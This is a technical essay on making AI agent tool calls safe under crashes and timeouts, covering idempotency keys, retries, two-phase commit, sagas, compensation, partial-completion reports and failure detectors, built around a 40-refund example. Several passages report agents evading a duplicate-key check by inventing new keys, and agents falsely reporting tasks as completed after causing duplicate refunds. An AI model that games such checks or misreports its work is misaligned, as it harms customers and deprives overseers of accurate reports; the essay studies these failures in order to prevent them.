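How well a key protects against a duplicate depends on how the provider handles it. In Li's simulated billing service, which follows the conventions of the payment company Stripe, a request that repeats a key with a different amount gets an error instead of a refund. Providers may also delete old keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how agents react to timeouts, assumes a provider that keeps keys for 24 hours. After that, a retry with the right key is no safer than one without a key.

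### Saving the record with the effect

Step 3 has the same gap as the task queue, because the provider can crash between paying the refund and storing the key. If it keeps its keys in a separate log, paying first can lead to a second refund, and logging the key first can lead to an "already done" reply for a refund that was never paid. The provider could log "starting" before the payment and "finished" after it. A crash between the two entries would then leave a "starting" with no "finished", which shows that the refund may or may not have been paid.

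The solution is to store the effect and the record in one atomic change, so that neither can exist without the other. *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, describes RIFL, a mechanism that does this to turn at-least-once requests into exactly-once ones for large storage systems. Each client has a unique number and numbers its own requests, and the two numbers together identify a request. When a server carries out a request, it also creates a *completion record* that contains the identifier and the result to return. A 2015 blog summary of the paper quotes its central rule, that the server must create the completion record atomically with the change to the data. The record must also be about as durable as the data.

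If the completion record exists after a crash, the change happened, and the server returns the stored result. If it doesn't exist, the change didn't happen, and the server can safely carry out the request. The server that receives a retry must have access to the record even if the data has moved to another machine, so RIFL moves the records with the data.

Payment protocols for agents don't always follow this rule. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a draft in which the server adds a cost to the running total before it sends the response. If the response is lost and the client retries without a stable key, the server can count the cost twice. The proposed repair saves the key, the cost and the result atomically. The paper also reports that one checkout protocol requires a key in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in its MCP version.

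An agent's runtime cannot apply RIFL's rule to the refunds on its own, because no single write can update both the runtime's record and the provider's ledger. The provider has to keep the completion record, since the refunds happen on its side. The runtime's record is still useful because it stores the key and shows which refunds are in doubt.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured what each of these parts contributes by crashing an agent runtime at chosen moments and comparing its record with that of a simulated target. The complete design, with a durable record, idempotency keys and a check of the target after each crash, repeated no effects in 200 trials that combined crashes and replayed requests. Simpler designs repeated 117. When Xu switched off the check but kept the keys, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the effect,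 the runtime couldn't determine whether the action had happened. So keys protect the customer from a second refund, but the agent also needs to check the target before it can tell the manager whether the first refund went through.

### When a model rewrites the request

An ordinary program retries by running the same code with the same values, but a language model may rewrite the request with different wording, a different order of arguments or a new random identifier. The provider treats a request with a new identifier as a new refund. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that the standard protections all assume the caller will send an identical request when it retries, which a restored agent often doesn't do.

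Letting the model choose the key is risky. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) ran a pilot in which a model had to label each of its actions with a key, and a wrapper blocked any repeat of the same key. This didn't detectably reduce harm. In one version, the wrapper flagged repeats of finished work three times, and each time the model avoided the check by inventing a new key. The pilot had only 17 episodes and one fairly small model, but Trofimov and Novikov also cite an experiment called Rubicon, in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 crash recoveries.

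Stronger models did much better in Li's tests. When every service accepted keys, agents attached one in 98% of episodes with a fault. They sent 432 retries with the original key after a timeout on a request that was still in flight, and none caused a duplicate. Only two retries replaced an existing key, in one case by adding "-retry1", and both caused duplicates. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key with the first attempt. The contrast with Rubicon may be partly because an agent still has the old key in its context after a timeout alone, but may not after a restart.

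Whether a model reuses a key can also depend on the prompt's wording. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, a valid key together with an invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

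The runtime could instead compute the key from the content of the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* does this with a hash, a short value computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request's contents and the approximate time. The hash changes if the model rewords a note attached to the refund or if the retry falls in the next time period. Two different refunds could also get the same key, for example if a customer was overcharged by $5 on each of two purchases and the refund requests are identical.

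Trofimov and Novikov estimated how often such problems would arise. They examined 30 recorded cases in which an agent did harm while recovering from a half-finished block of code. Keys based on content would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of these cases. But in 30 episodes, the same keys would also have matched actions that the task required, such as adding a product again after the agent had emptied the shopping cart.

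So the key should belong to the intended action rather than to the text of the request. This is easy in the refund task, because the agent's side accepted a list of 40 refunds before it started. The runtime can give each line a key and offer the model a tool that takes only the line number. The runtime then fills in the key and the amount, so changes in the model's wording don't affect either. If a new session has no record of the earlier request to refund customer 17 and repeats it, the runtime uses the same key.

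This is harder for open-ended tasks with no list. The runtime can assign a key when the model first proposes an action, but someone or something must then judge whether a later, differently worded proposal is the same action. Keys also don't prevent an action that is wrong the first time. In six of Trofimov and Novikov's 30 harmful recoveries, the agent made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

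### Checking before retrying

Many services don't accept keys. With those services, the agent can check whether the action happened before repeating it. *Verified Tool Calls* describes a wrapper whose check can return true, false or unknown, and which retries only if the check returns false.

Li tested how well checking works, using six simulated services and nine recent models in 25,930 episodes. The six strongest models almost always checked after a timeout. They caused a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes when the action had taken effect and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the original request was still in flight. In the second case, the agent checks, correctly finds nothing, and sends the request again before the original arrives.

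Li proves that checking alone can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in flight. A request that hasn't taken effect may be lost or merely slow, and until a slow request takes effect, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that eventually retries a lost request, as it must to finish the task, will also retry a slow one if the delay is long enough.

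Waiting before checking works well when the delay has a known limit. When requests took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged up to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. Offering keys on every service did more, cutting the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4% with no other change.

A misleading check on whether an action went through can be worse than no check. The strong models duplicated about 30% of non-idempotent actions on services that offered a check, compared with 13% of actions on a service that didn't. They trusted the check even though it couldn't show a slow request that hadn't yet taken effect, whereas without one they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. The overseer would rarely have noticed a duplicate, because agents that had caused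 one reported the task as completed 90% of the time.

According to *RetryBench*, a retry is justified when either it carries a valid key for the same action or there is proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and cannot have one later. A "not found" result is such proof only if the provider guarantees that it is. The table below applies this rule to customer 17 and shows how many refunds the customer receives.

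| What the runtime does after the timeout | Original request failed for good | Original request still in flight | Refund already paid but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it again with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends it again with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not send it again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row is right in every column. *RetryBench* counts a retry without the key as unjustified even if it turns out well.

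### What current runtimes guarantee

Durable execution systems record the result of each step a program takes. After a crash, the program starts again, reads the recorded results and continues from where it stopped. But a call to an outside service whose reply never arrived has no recorded result, so the system must either repeat the call or leave its outcome unresolved. According to Zheng and colleagues, these systems also depend on the program making the same calls when it runs again, which a language model may not do.

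Frameworks for building agents often save checkpoints for similar reasons. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 major frameworks and coding assistants in early 2026 and found that none enforced exactly-once execution of tool calls. They collected user reports that tools ran again when LangGraph resumed and that retries in n8n caused repeated charges. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding an agent doesn't undo its external effects. These user reports show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

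Research systems cover more of the problem, but they also leave parts of it out. Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue of anomalies lists what several of them aim to provide. Atomix can hold back effects until it is safe to release them, but doesn't guarantee exactly-once execution across crashes. Cordon relies on idempotent tools. RAC focuses on compensation (later actions that offset earlier ones) and has no idempotency keys.

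Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that is unusually explicit about its limits. It saves its intention before each external call, makes the call, and then records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. After a crash, there are three cases:

- If there is no saved intention, the runtime never made the call.
- If there is an intention and the runtime can certify that the call didn't start, it cancels the intention.
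- If the call may have started, the outcome is unknown. The runtime doesn't repeat the call, and may settle the matter only through a check designed for that provider, such as a query for a receipt.

A timeout never counts as evidence that nothing happened. Zhang says that this is not an exactly-once guarantee and that restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse external effects. This seems a better promise to an overseer than "reliable execution", because the overseer knows which outcomes the runtime will leave open.

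*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) can offer a stronger guarantee because its design controls the database where the effect happens. It stores a unique identifier in the same transaction as the effect, much as RIFL does. If the response is then lost, the client's status is "outcome unknown", and the client can learn the outcome by retrying or querying with the identifier.

These protections take time. Xu's complete runtime handled about one-seventh as many actions as the simplest design. That slowdown would matter for a system making thousands of small changes a second, but it matters little for 40 refunds before noon. The runtime also did not mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so when Xu made saving the evidence fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved.

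### Refund number 17

When a request times out, the agent should record the outcome as "unknown" and then check the system where the effect would have happened. At 9:20 and 30 seconds, the runtime marks customer 17's refund as unknown. The agent doesn't email the customer, because it promised to send each email only after the refund appeared in the ledger. The other refunds don't depend on this one, so the agent continues with customer 18.

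The runtime then queries the provider for the status of the refund with the key "R-0412/17/refund". Searching by name and amount would be less safe because it might return a different refund to the same person.

- *Paid*: the runtime marks the refund as done and saves the provider's reference number. The agent can send the email.
- *Refused or permanently failed*: the runtime marks it as not done. The agent can try again once someone has dealt with the cause. This is a new attempt, and it may need a new key if the provider would otherwise return the stored refusal.
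- *Pending*: the refund stays unknown, and the runtime asks again later.
- *Not found*: the refund also stays unknown, unless the provider guarantees that the request can no longer take effect. The runtime can send the request again with the same key and amount, provided that the provider still honours the key.

If the provider doesn't support keys but states a maximum processing time, the runtime can wait for that time plus any delay before refunds appear in the ledger, then check again. If the provider offers neither, the runtime should not send a second request, and a person may have to phone the provider.

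Suppose the provider's systems go down at 9:21 and are still down at noon. The report is due anyway, and its entry for customer 17 could read:

> The status of customer 17's $15.20 refund is unknown. I sent the refund request at 9:20 and received no reply. The provider has not answered status queries since 9:21. I have not resent the request or emailed the customer. The request may still take effect, so I ask that you not issue this refund by hand until the provider confirms the status of key R-0412/17/refund.

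The last sentence matters because a colleague who issues the refund through the provider's website will probably create a request with no key or a new one. The provider would have no reason to connect that request with the agent's. It might also accept the amount, because the overcharge is only part of what customer 17 originally paid. The manager may still reasonably decide that a possible second payment of $15.20 is better than keeping an annoyed customer waiting, but the agent shouldn't make that decision silently by retrying.

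## Tasks that are only partly completed

The manager assigned 40 refunds, so the noon report has to cover more than customer 17. Suppose that each refund succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 succeed is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about a third of runs end with at least one refund missing. If the 40 emails are equally reliable, all 80 effects exist in only 45% of runs. The chance that all 40 refunds fail is 1 in 10⁸⁰, so practically every run that falls short is partly completed.

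A single "done" or "failed" is wrong for all of these runs. In the typical case, 39 customers have their money and one doesn't.

Real failures often cluster. If the provider goes down, every later refund fails. At the same average failure rate, clustered failures make partly completed runs rarer but leave more customers unpaid in each one.

A single tool call can also stop halfway, for example when it updates several records. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with tools that failed before, during and after a change. In the main test, which used two small Llama models, the change went through but the reply was lost. Agents completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered from the fault in only 47% of the cases where they had completed the same task without it. Commercial models showed the same gap. When the fault came partway through a change, simple retries,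 idempotency keys on each call and a local journal all failed on the multi-part workflows tested. One likely reason is that a key identifies a whole call and doesn't show which parts of it took effect.

### Two-phase commit

Databases avoid partial completion with two-phase commit, a protocol that makes several systems either all apply a change or all drop it. Suppose, unrealistically, that the payment ledger and the mail server both support it, and that customer 1's refund and email must happen together. The runtime is the coordinator, and the ledger and mail server are the participants.

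1. *Prepare.* The coordinator asks each participant whether it can do its part.
2. *Vote.* The ledger reserves the money, saves everything it needs to pay the refund, and answers "prepared". The mail server does the same for the email. Either may answer "abort" instead.
3. *Decision.* If both voted "prepared", the coordinator saves the decision "commit" and sends it to both. If one refused or didn't answer in time, the decision is "abort".
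4. *Acknowledgement.* Each participant carries out the decision and confirms it. Until both have confirmed, the coordinator must remember the decision, because a participant that crashed after voting will need it when it restarts.

Gray and Lamport count 3*N* − 1 messages for *N* participants, or five for the ledger and the mail server. They leave out the acknowledgements and assume that one participant votes without being asked.

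Before voting, a participant may abort for any reason. After voting "prepared", it must be able to commit even if it crashes and restarts. It may no longer abort on its own, because the coordinator may already have told the other participant to commit.

This is why the protocol can block. Suppose the coordinator crashes after both votes but before the ledger or the mail server receives the decision. The two can exchange messages, but these would show only that both voted "prepared". The coordinator may have saved "commit", or it may have timed out waiting for a late vote and saved "abort". So the ledger can neither pay the refund nor release the money until the coordinator recovers.

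### Commit protocols that don't block

Dale Skeen's non-blocking commit (1981) led to three-phase commit. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that it adds a "pre-commit" message between the vote and the commit. The coordinator sends this message to tell participants that the vote was unanimous, and commits only after they have all acknowledged it. If the coordinator then crashes, the surviving participants can work out what to do. If one of them never received the pre-commit, nobody can have committed yet, so they can all safely abort. If all of them received it, everyone must have voted "prepared", so they can commit.

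This reasoning requires the participants to know which of them have crashed. *Consus* (2016), a paper on a distributed database, notes that three-phase commit assumes fail-stop crashes, a much stronger assumption than two-phase commit makes. If the network splits the participants into two groups, each may treat the other as crashed. A group that received the pre-commit could then commit while the other aborts.

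Gray and Lamport also found gaps in the non-blocking protocols of their time. Most tried to repair two-phase commit by choosing a new coordinator when the first one failed. But a classic textbook that discussed this approach didn't explain what a participant should do if two processes claimed to be the coordinator. They knew of no non-blocking protocol that had a complete algorithm and a proof that it met a clearly stated condition.

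The Paxos Commit protocol stores participants' votes on 2*F* + 1 processes called acceptors. A vote counts once a majority of the acceptors has saved it, and the transaction commits only if every participant's saved vote is "prepared". If the leader process crashes, a replacement can recover the votes from any majority of acceptors. If a participant's vote is missing, the new leader can try to have "aborted" saved in its place. Two rival leaders may delay the result but can't produce conflicting decisions.

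Paxos Commit keeps working with up to *F* acceptors down. With five participants and *F* = 1, it takes 17 messages, compared with 12 for two-phase commit. With *F* = 0, it has a single acceptor and reduces to two-phase commit.

### Why outside services don't take part

All these protocols need participants that can prepare, and most services that agents use can't. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) points out that ordinary web interfaces, mail servers and file systems have no prepare step. A mail server that replies 250 after receiving a message has already taken responsibility for delivering it, and the server has no earlier reply to indicate that it can send the message but will wait for a decision.

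A payment provider also has good reason not to let customers' software coordinate transactions, because a crash at the shop could tie up money in the provider's ledger for hours.

Some services offer a weaker arrangement called Try-Confirm-Cancel. A hotel, for example, might hold a room until six o'clock and wait for the customer to confirm or cancel. Because the hold expires, the hotel won't keep the room indefinitely for a customer who never replies, but a customer who confirms at five past six may have lost the room.

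The manager wouldn't want all 40 refunds to be one transaction, since one customer's closed account would then stop the other 39. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only effects that must all happen or not happen at all. In this task, each group would be one customer's refund and the email about it.

### Sagas and compensation

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative for long tasks in *Sagas* (1987). A saga is a sequence of steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ to offset it. If step 4 fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order.

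In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then can't book a car. A saga would cancel the hotel and then the flight, in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

No participant has to wait for a coordinator, so a saga can't block the way two-phase commit can. But others can see and act on a half-finished task. The hotel may turn away another guest before the agent cancels the booking. A compensation also doesn't erase the original step. The traveller may pay a cancellation fee, and the card statement will show both the charge and the refund.

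Garcia-Molina and Salem also described forward recovery, in which the system keeps working towards the end of the saga instead of undoing it. This suits the refund task much better, because to compensate for a refund, the agent would have to charge the customer again, restoring an overcharge the shop never had a right to. If the provider fails after 16 refunds, the agent should leave those in place and finish the other 24 later.

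Proposals differ on whether permission to take an action includes permission to compensate for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy that allows an action under some condition also allows its compensation if that condition stops holding. In Zhang's Agent libOS, any compensation would need its own authorisation. The second rule seems safer for payments, because few managers who let an agent refund customers would expect it to charge them as well.

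### Effects that cannot be compensated

An agent can't take back an email it has sent. It can send a correction, but the customer may already have read the first message and spent money because of it.

Sagas therefore run the steps that have a compensation first and leave the irreversible step until nothing else is likely to fail. Any step after it should be one the agent can repeat until it works. For each customer, the agent issues the refund before it sends the email. That way, a failed refund doesn't leave the customer with a false promise, and if the email fails, the customer still has the money and someone can get in touch another way.

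In Atomix, a system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, the runtime enforces this order. Developers label each tool by whether its effects can be reversed. When an agent books a hotel and then emails a confirmation, the runtime makes the booking at once but holds the email until the transaction commits. If the transaction aborts, the runtime discards the email and cancels the booking.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that the system should not send, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had dropped its plan. Atomix sent none of them, whereas a plain saga sent 400. Both sent all 500 emails in a matching set that should go out. But Atomix's protection depends on correct labels, and when the experimenters mislabelled the email tool, it sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails.

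Holding an email also makes it possible for the agent to misreport it as sent. Atomix returns a "queued" status for a held email, which a model could easily relay as "I've emailed the customer". If the transaction later aborts, the email will never go out. So the runtime should report which emails went out, based on what it released.

Atomix can't make several irreversible effects happen together. It has to release them one at a time, so if the second fails permanently, the first has already happened. Atomix then stops and records which effects happened and which didn't. When the task is to send 40 emails, no runtime can provide more than such a record.

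### When a compensation fails

A compensation can fail like any other action. Suppose the agent tries to cancel the hotel and gets no reply. It now doesn't know whether the room is still booked, or whether the cancellation is still on its way. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, say that such a timeout creates another evidence problem and must not count as a successful rollback. Whether the agent can safely repeat the cancellation depends on whether the service recognises duplicates.

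Zhu and colleagues' system also blocks a compensation while there is, or may still be, a later effect that depends on the original step. For example, if the email to customer 5 might still be on its way, cancelling that customer's refund could make the email false.

Other agents' actions can also make a partly completed task harder to undo. If one agent books a hotel room and a second agent arranges a meeting there, the first can't cancel the booking without affecting the meeting. The Five-Plane architecture paper concedes that compensation is hard when several agents' actions interleave.

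When a compensation can't succeed, a person has to take over and needs to know exactly which effects remain. Atomix labels each effect of an aborted transaction "clean" if the compensation worked, "leaked" if the effect was irreversible and had already gone out, or "unresolved" in cases such as a failed compensation. It passes leaked and unresolved effects to an operator.

### How agents undo their work

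Few agent systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined had a rollback mechanism.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) was an early attempt to bring sagas to language models. It pairs each operation with a compensation and keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations. It stores this history outside the model, and separate validation agents check each step against the task's constraints.

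Chang and Geng used a planning problem about driving guests to a wedding to show why the outside history matters. At 1:00, an alert announced heavy traffic near the airport. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which Pat left for the airport at 1:05, although under the existing plan Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that replaced past events like this when issuing refunds could refund customers twice.

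The experiments covered four planning problems, with no real bookings to cancel, and Chang and Geng reported no overall success rates. Perera and colleagues later tried to run the published code, which failed, so they repaired it. In one test with a permanent failure and no limit on spending, the repaired SagaLLM kept making new plans, using 5 million tokens and performing about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. This result may reflect the repairs as well as the design.

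Perera and colleagues' own system, RAC, uses ordinary software to handle rollback instead of leaving it to the model. The software logs every tool call. If a call fails, it tries again, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes back through the log and compensates each completed call. Developers can declare which tool reverses which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If they haven't, a language model guesses which tool to use.

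In the hardest test, the "Grand Rollback", an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and the repaired SagaLLM in one. A standard LangGraph agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but all of them failed at least once, even though cancelling two flights is not a demanding task.

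RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for that tool. This is wrong for email, which has no compensation because its effect is permanent. A runtime should treat a tool with no known compensation as irreversible unless someone has confirmed that the tool only reads data.

### Holding changes back until a check

The alternative to undoing effects is to delay them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that lets an agent work on a private copy of its files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the runtime checks the task as a whole, then either applies the file changes and releases the messages, or discards everything.

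Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks routine, but the message may reveal the key. Across 45 workflows with similar risks, an unprotected agent took the harmful action every time. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the perfect score probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere.

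They also tested recovery from steps that damaged local files. Cordon undid the damage in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue in all 15 trials. The best method based on Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, let the agent continue in 12.

Cordon guarantees a clean rollback only until it starts sending messages from its outbox. If it crashes while sending a message, it resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through. Otherwise, it leaves the message for audit or compensation. In the refund task, Cordon could hold all 40 requests and catch a wrong total before any money moved, but once it started releasing them, the task could still stop partway, at customer 17.

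*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea to smaller pieces of work. Its data-analysis agent works in short cycles of exploring, executing and validating. If a cycle fails validation, the system discards the cycle's changes and removes the failed attempt from the agent's memory. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks, this raised the score to 74.6%, from 64.0% with Claude Code using the same Qwen model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gain was only from 74.2% to 77.4%.

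On the environmental tasks in that benchmark, leaving failed attempts in the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. So leftovers from a failed step can also mislead the agent itself. But none of these tasks changed anything outside the agent's workspace. Removing a failed attempt from memory would be dangerous if the agent had paid a refund during that attempt, unless the runtime kept its own record.

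Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on tasks that change outside records, using simulated customer service for a shop. When 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix finished 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or stray effects. Most alternatives, including a plain saga, did so for between 0% and 7% of tasks. A simpler method that restores a checkpoint and replays the steps finished 53%. With 30 tasks each, that difference is too small to show which method is better, although the simpler one did worse on the email test. Atomix runs as a single process and can't protect against calls that bypass it.

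Most of these systems are weakest when a task is partly completed and some outcomes are also unknown, as in the refund task. Zhu and colleagues' system handles this case by keeping a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far. For customer 17, the list would include "paid", "not paid" and "still in flight". The system blocks any action that would add a violation, such as paying twice, in even one of these situations, and it certifies the task as complete only if the goal holds in all of them. Meanwhile, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on which situation is true.

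In a test where both versions had this safety check, two small models reached certified completion in 9 of 58 cases when they saw only the evidence, and in 30 of 58 when a planner also suggested the next action. In a separate test without language models, simple fixed rules completed as many tasks as the planner, 28 of 37. Good advice of some kind seems to matter more than elaborate planning. The tasks were synthetic, and the system received a list of everything the service might do, which a real payment provider wouldn't supply.

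### What a partial report should contain

No current system can guarantee that all 40 refunds happen or none do, so the report has to say which ones did. It should give the refund and the email separate entries for each customer, and put each entry under one of four headings:

- *Done*: the effect exists, and the runtime has evidence of it, such as the provider's reference number.
- *Not done*: the effect doesn't exist, and no earlier request can still produce it.
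- *Undone*: the effect existed, and a confirmed compensation has offset it.
- *Unknown*: the runtime can't yet tell. This includes an effect whose compensation received no reply.

"Undone" needs its own heading because a reversed payment can leave the ledger balance looking as if nothing had happened. The customer may have seen the money arrive and leave, and may have an email about it. Zhu and colleagues similarly point out that tests of agents can miss an extra irreversible action if they check only the final state.

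The standard for "not done" has to be strict because someone may then pay the refund by hand.

The report must also cover what happens next. Zhu and colleagues say a practical handoff should list the requests made, the known effects, the open possibilities, the remaining obligations, the permitted next actions and the resources used. It should also name who is responsible for each obligation. Otherwise, the manager may assume the agent will finish the refunds while the agent's side assumes the manager has taken over.

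The runtime should build this report from the 40 lines it accepted at the start, not from the model's summary, because a model may leave out the parts it didn't do. If every line must appear under some heading in the report, a forgotten customer will still appear in it.

### A report on the forty refunds

Suppose the agent has paid 16 refunds by 9:20. At 9:17 the manager wrote that customer 12 hadn't been overcharged and asked the agent to cancel that refund. The provider cancelled it a minute later, but the email to customer 12 had already gone out. The mail server also rejected customer 5's address.

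The request for customer 17 then received no reply. When the agent moved on to customer 18, the provider refused the connection before the runtime could send the request. The runtime stopped there, because each further attempt risked adding another unknown outcome. The provider is still down at noon, when the runtime sends this report:

> Task R-0412 is partly completed as of 12:00. I stopped at 9:21 because the payment provider was refusing connections. It is still down.
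>
> **Refunds**
>
> - Done: 15, totalling $228.75 (customers 1–11 and 13–16). Each appeared once in the ledger when I last read it at 9:20.
> - Undone: 1, for $14.95 (customer 12). I paid it at 9:15, and the provider cancelled it at 9:18 at your request.
> - Unknown: 1, for $15.20 (customer 17). I sent the request at 9:20 and received no reply. It may still take effect.
> - Not done: 23, totalling $353.50 (customers 18–40). I have not sent the provider these requests.
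>
> **Emails**
>
> - Done: 15 (customers 1–4 and 6–16). The mail server accepted them, but I can't confirm delivery. Customer 12's email says that we have paid a refund, which is no longer true.
> - Not done: 25. The mail server rejected customer 5's address. I have not emailed customers 17–40 because I have not seen their refunds in the ledger.
>
> I will query the provider every ten minutes. When it is back, I will settle customer 17's refund, pay customers 18–40, and email each customer once their refund appears in the ledger. I will send you another report by 15:00, even if nothing has changed.
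>
> I need you to decide whether to send customer 12 a correction, because I have permission to send only one email per customer. I also need a working address for customer 5, unless you can contact them another way.
>
> Please do not pay customers 17–40 by hand while I hold this task. If you want to take it over, please reply "cancel R-0412" and wait for me to confirm that I have stopped. Even then, customer 17's refund will have to wait until the provider confirms whether my request took effect.

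A program can check this report without understanding the prose. The four refund counts add up to 40, the amounts add up to the $612.40 that the agent's side accepted at nine o'clock, and the two email counts add up to 40. These checks would catch a missing customer, but someone has to compare the report with the ledger to catch a refund listed under the wrong heading.

The end condition has also changed to require refunds for 39 customers, because the manager withdrew customer 12. The runtime should save that change with the manager's message and the time it arrived. Otherwise, a new model session that starts from the original list could find customer 12 without a refund and pay it again.

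## Detecting an agent that has stopped or stalled

After the noon report, the manager expects nothing more until 15:00. If the machine that runs the agent loses power at 12:10, nobody at the shop will notice for almost three hours, and 23 customers will wait longer for their money. Even at 15:00, the manager will know only that no report has arrived. The agent or its machine may have crashed or be running slowly, or the network may have lost the report.

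A refund request that times out leaves similar uncertainty, but the runtime can then check the refund's status with the provider. Here the uncertainty is about the runtime itself, which may be unable to respond.

### Crashed or just slow

In an asynchronous system, silence never proves that an agent has crashed, because a working agent could always take a little longer. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg use this to explain why no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of processes in such a system will agree on one value if even one may crash. The others can't tell whether it has crashed or is only "very slow".

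Their way around this is a failure detector that is allowed to make mistakes. It keeps a list of the processes it suspects of having crashed, and it can add a process to the list and later remove it. Chandra and Toueg describe detectors by two properties:

- *Completeness* means that the detector catches real crashes. In the strong form, every working process eventually suspects every crashed process, and never stops suspecting it. In the weak form, at least one working process does.
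- *Accuracy* limits false suspicions. In the strong form, nobody suspects a process before it crashes. In the weak form, there is at least one working process that nobody ever suspects. Both forms also have an "eventual" version, which allows mistakes up to some point in time and none after it.

A detector needs to be both complete and accurate. One that always suspects every agent is complete, and one that never suspects any is perfectly accurate, but both are useless.

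Most detectors rely on heartbeats, periodic messages whose absence counts as a sign of failure. In Chandra and Toueg's scheme, applied to the refund task:

1. The runtime sends "alive" at regular intervals, say once a minute.
2. A monitoring program on the manager's side suspects the runtime if no heartbeat arrives within a set timeout.
3. If a heartbeat then arrives after all, the monitor drops its suspicion and lengthens the timeout.

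A crashed runtime sends no more heartbeats, so the monitor eventually suspects it and never stops. Each time the monitor wrongly suspects a working runtime, it lengthens the timeout. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop. Without such a limit, they could continue forever. Chandra and Toueg point out that in practice the detector only has to behave well for long enough to finish the task. However, a longer timeout also means that the monitor takes longer to notice a real crash.

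A runtime should keep sending heartbeats after the work is done, until the manager's side confirms that it has the final report. Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, in *Heartbeat*, note that a process that stops sending looks the same as one that has crashed. If the runtime finishes the refunds at 14:10 and goes quiet, and its final report doesn't get through, the manager can't tell whether it finished or crashed.

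### What a false suspicion costs

A detector that makes mistakes is still useful if its mistakes cause only delay. Chandra and Toueg designed their agreement algorithms so that the detector's mistakes threaten liveness but not safety. If the detector malfunctions continuously, the processes may never reach a decision, but they will never reach two different ones.

Whether this holds for the refund task depends on what the manager does when it suspects the agent has stopped or stalled. If the manager reads the payment ledger, a false suspicion wastes a few seconds. If it gives the remaining refunds to a second agent, and the two agents use different idempotency keys, customers may get paid twice.

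Isis, an older toolkit for distributed programs, removed any working process that its detector wrongly suspected, in effect forcing it to crash so that the suspicion became true. The other programs then didn't have to deal with a suspected process that came back. But each mistake removed a working process, and too many mistakes could shut the system down, so Isis needed timeouts of more than ten seconds. Chandra and Toueg could set theirs close to the average delay because a mistake did so little harm in their system.

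### Detection time and mistake rate

A guarantee that holds only "eventually" is not much help to a manager with customers waiting. In *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000) replaced "eventually" with measurable quantities. *Detection time* is the time from the crash until the detector begins to suspect the process permanently. For false alarms, they measure the time from one mistake to the next and how long each mistake lasts. The *mistake rate* is one divided by the average time between mistakes.

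The share of time a detector is right does not show how often it raises false alarms. Suppose one detector wrongly suspects a working agent for four minutes in every 16, and another does so for one minute in every four. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second raises four times as many alarms, which matters if each alarm interrupts the manager.

Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of timing heartbeats, which restarts the timer whenever one arrives. If the last heartbeat before a crash spends ten minutes in the network, the timer starts ten minutes late, and the crash is detected ten minutes late. And if a heartbeat arrives unusually early, the next one has less time to arrive before the timer runs out.

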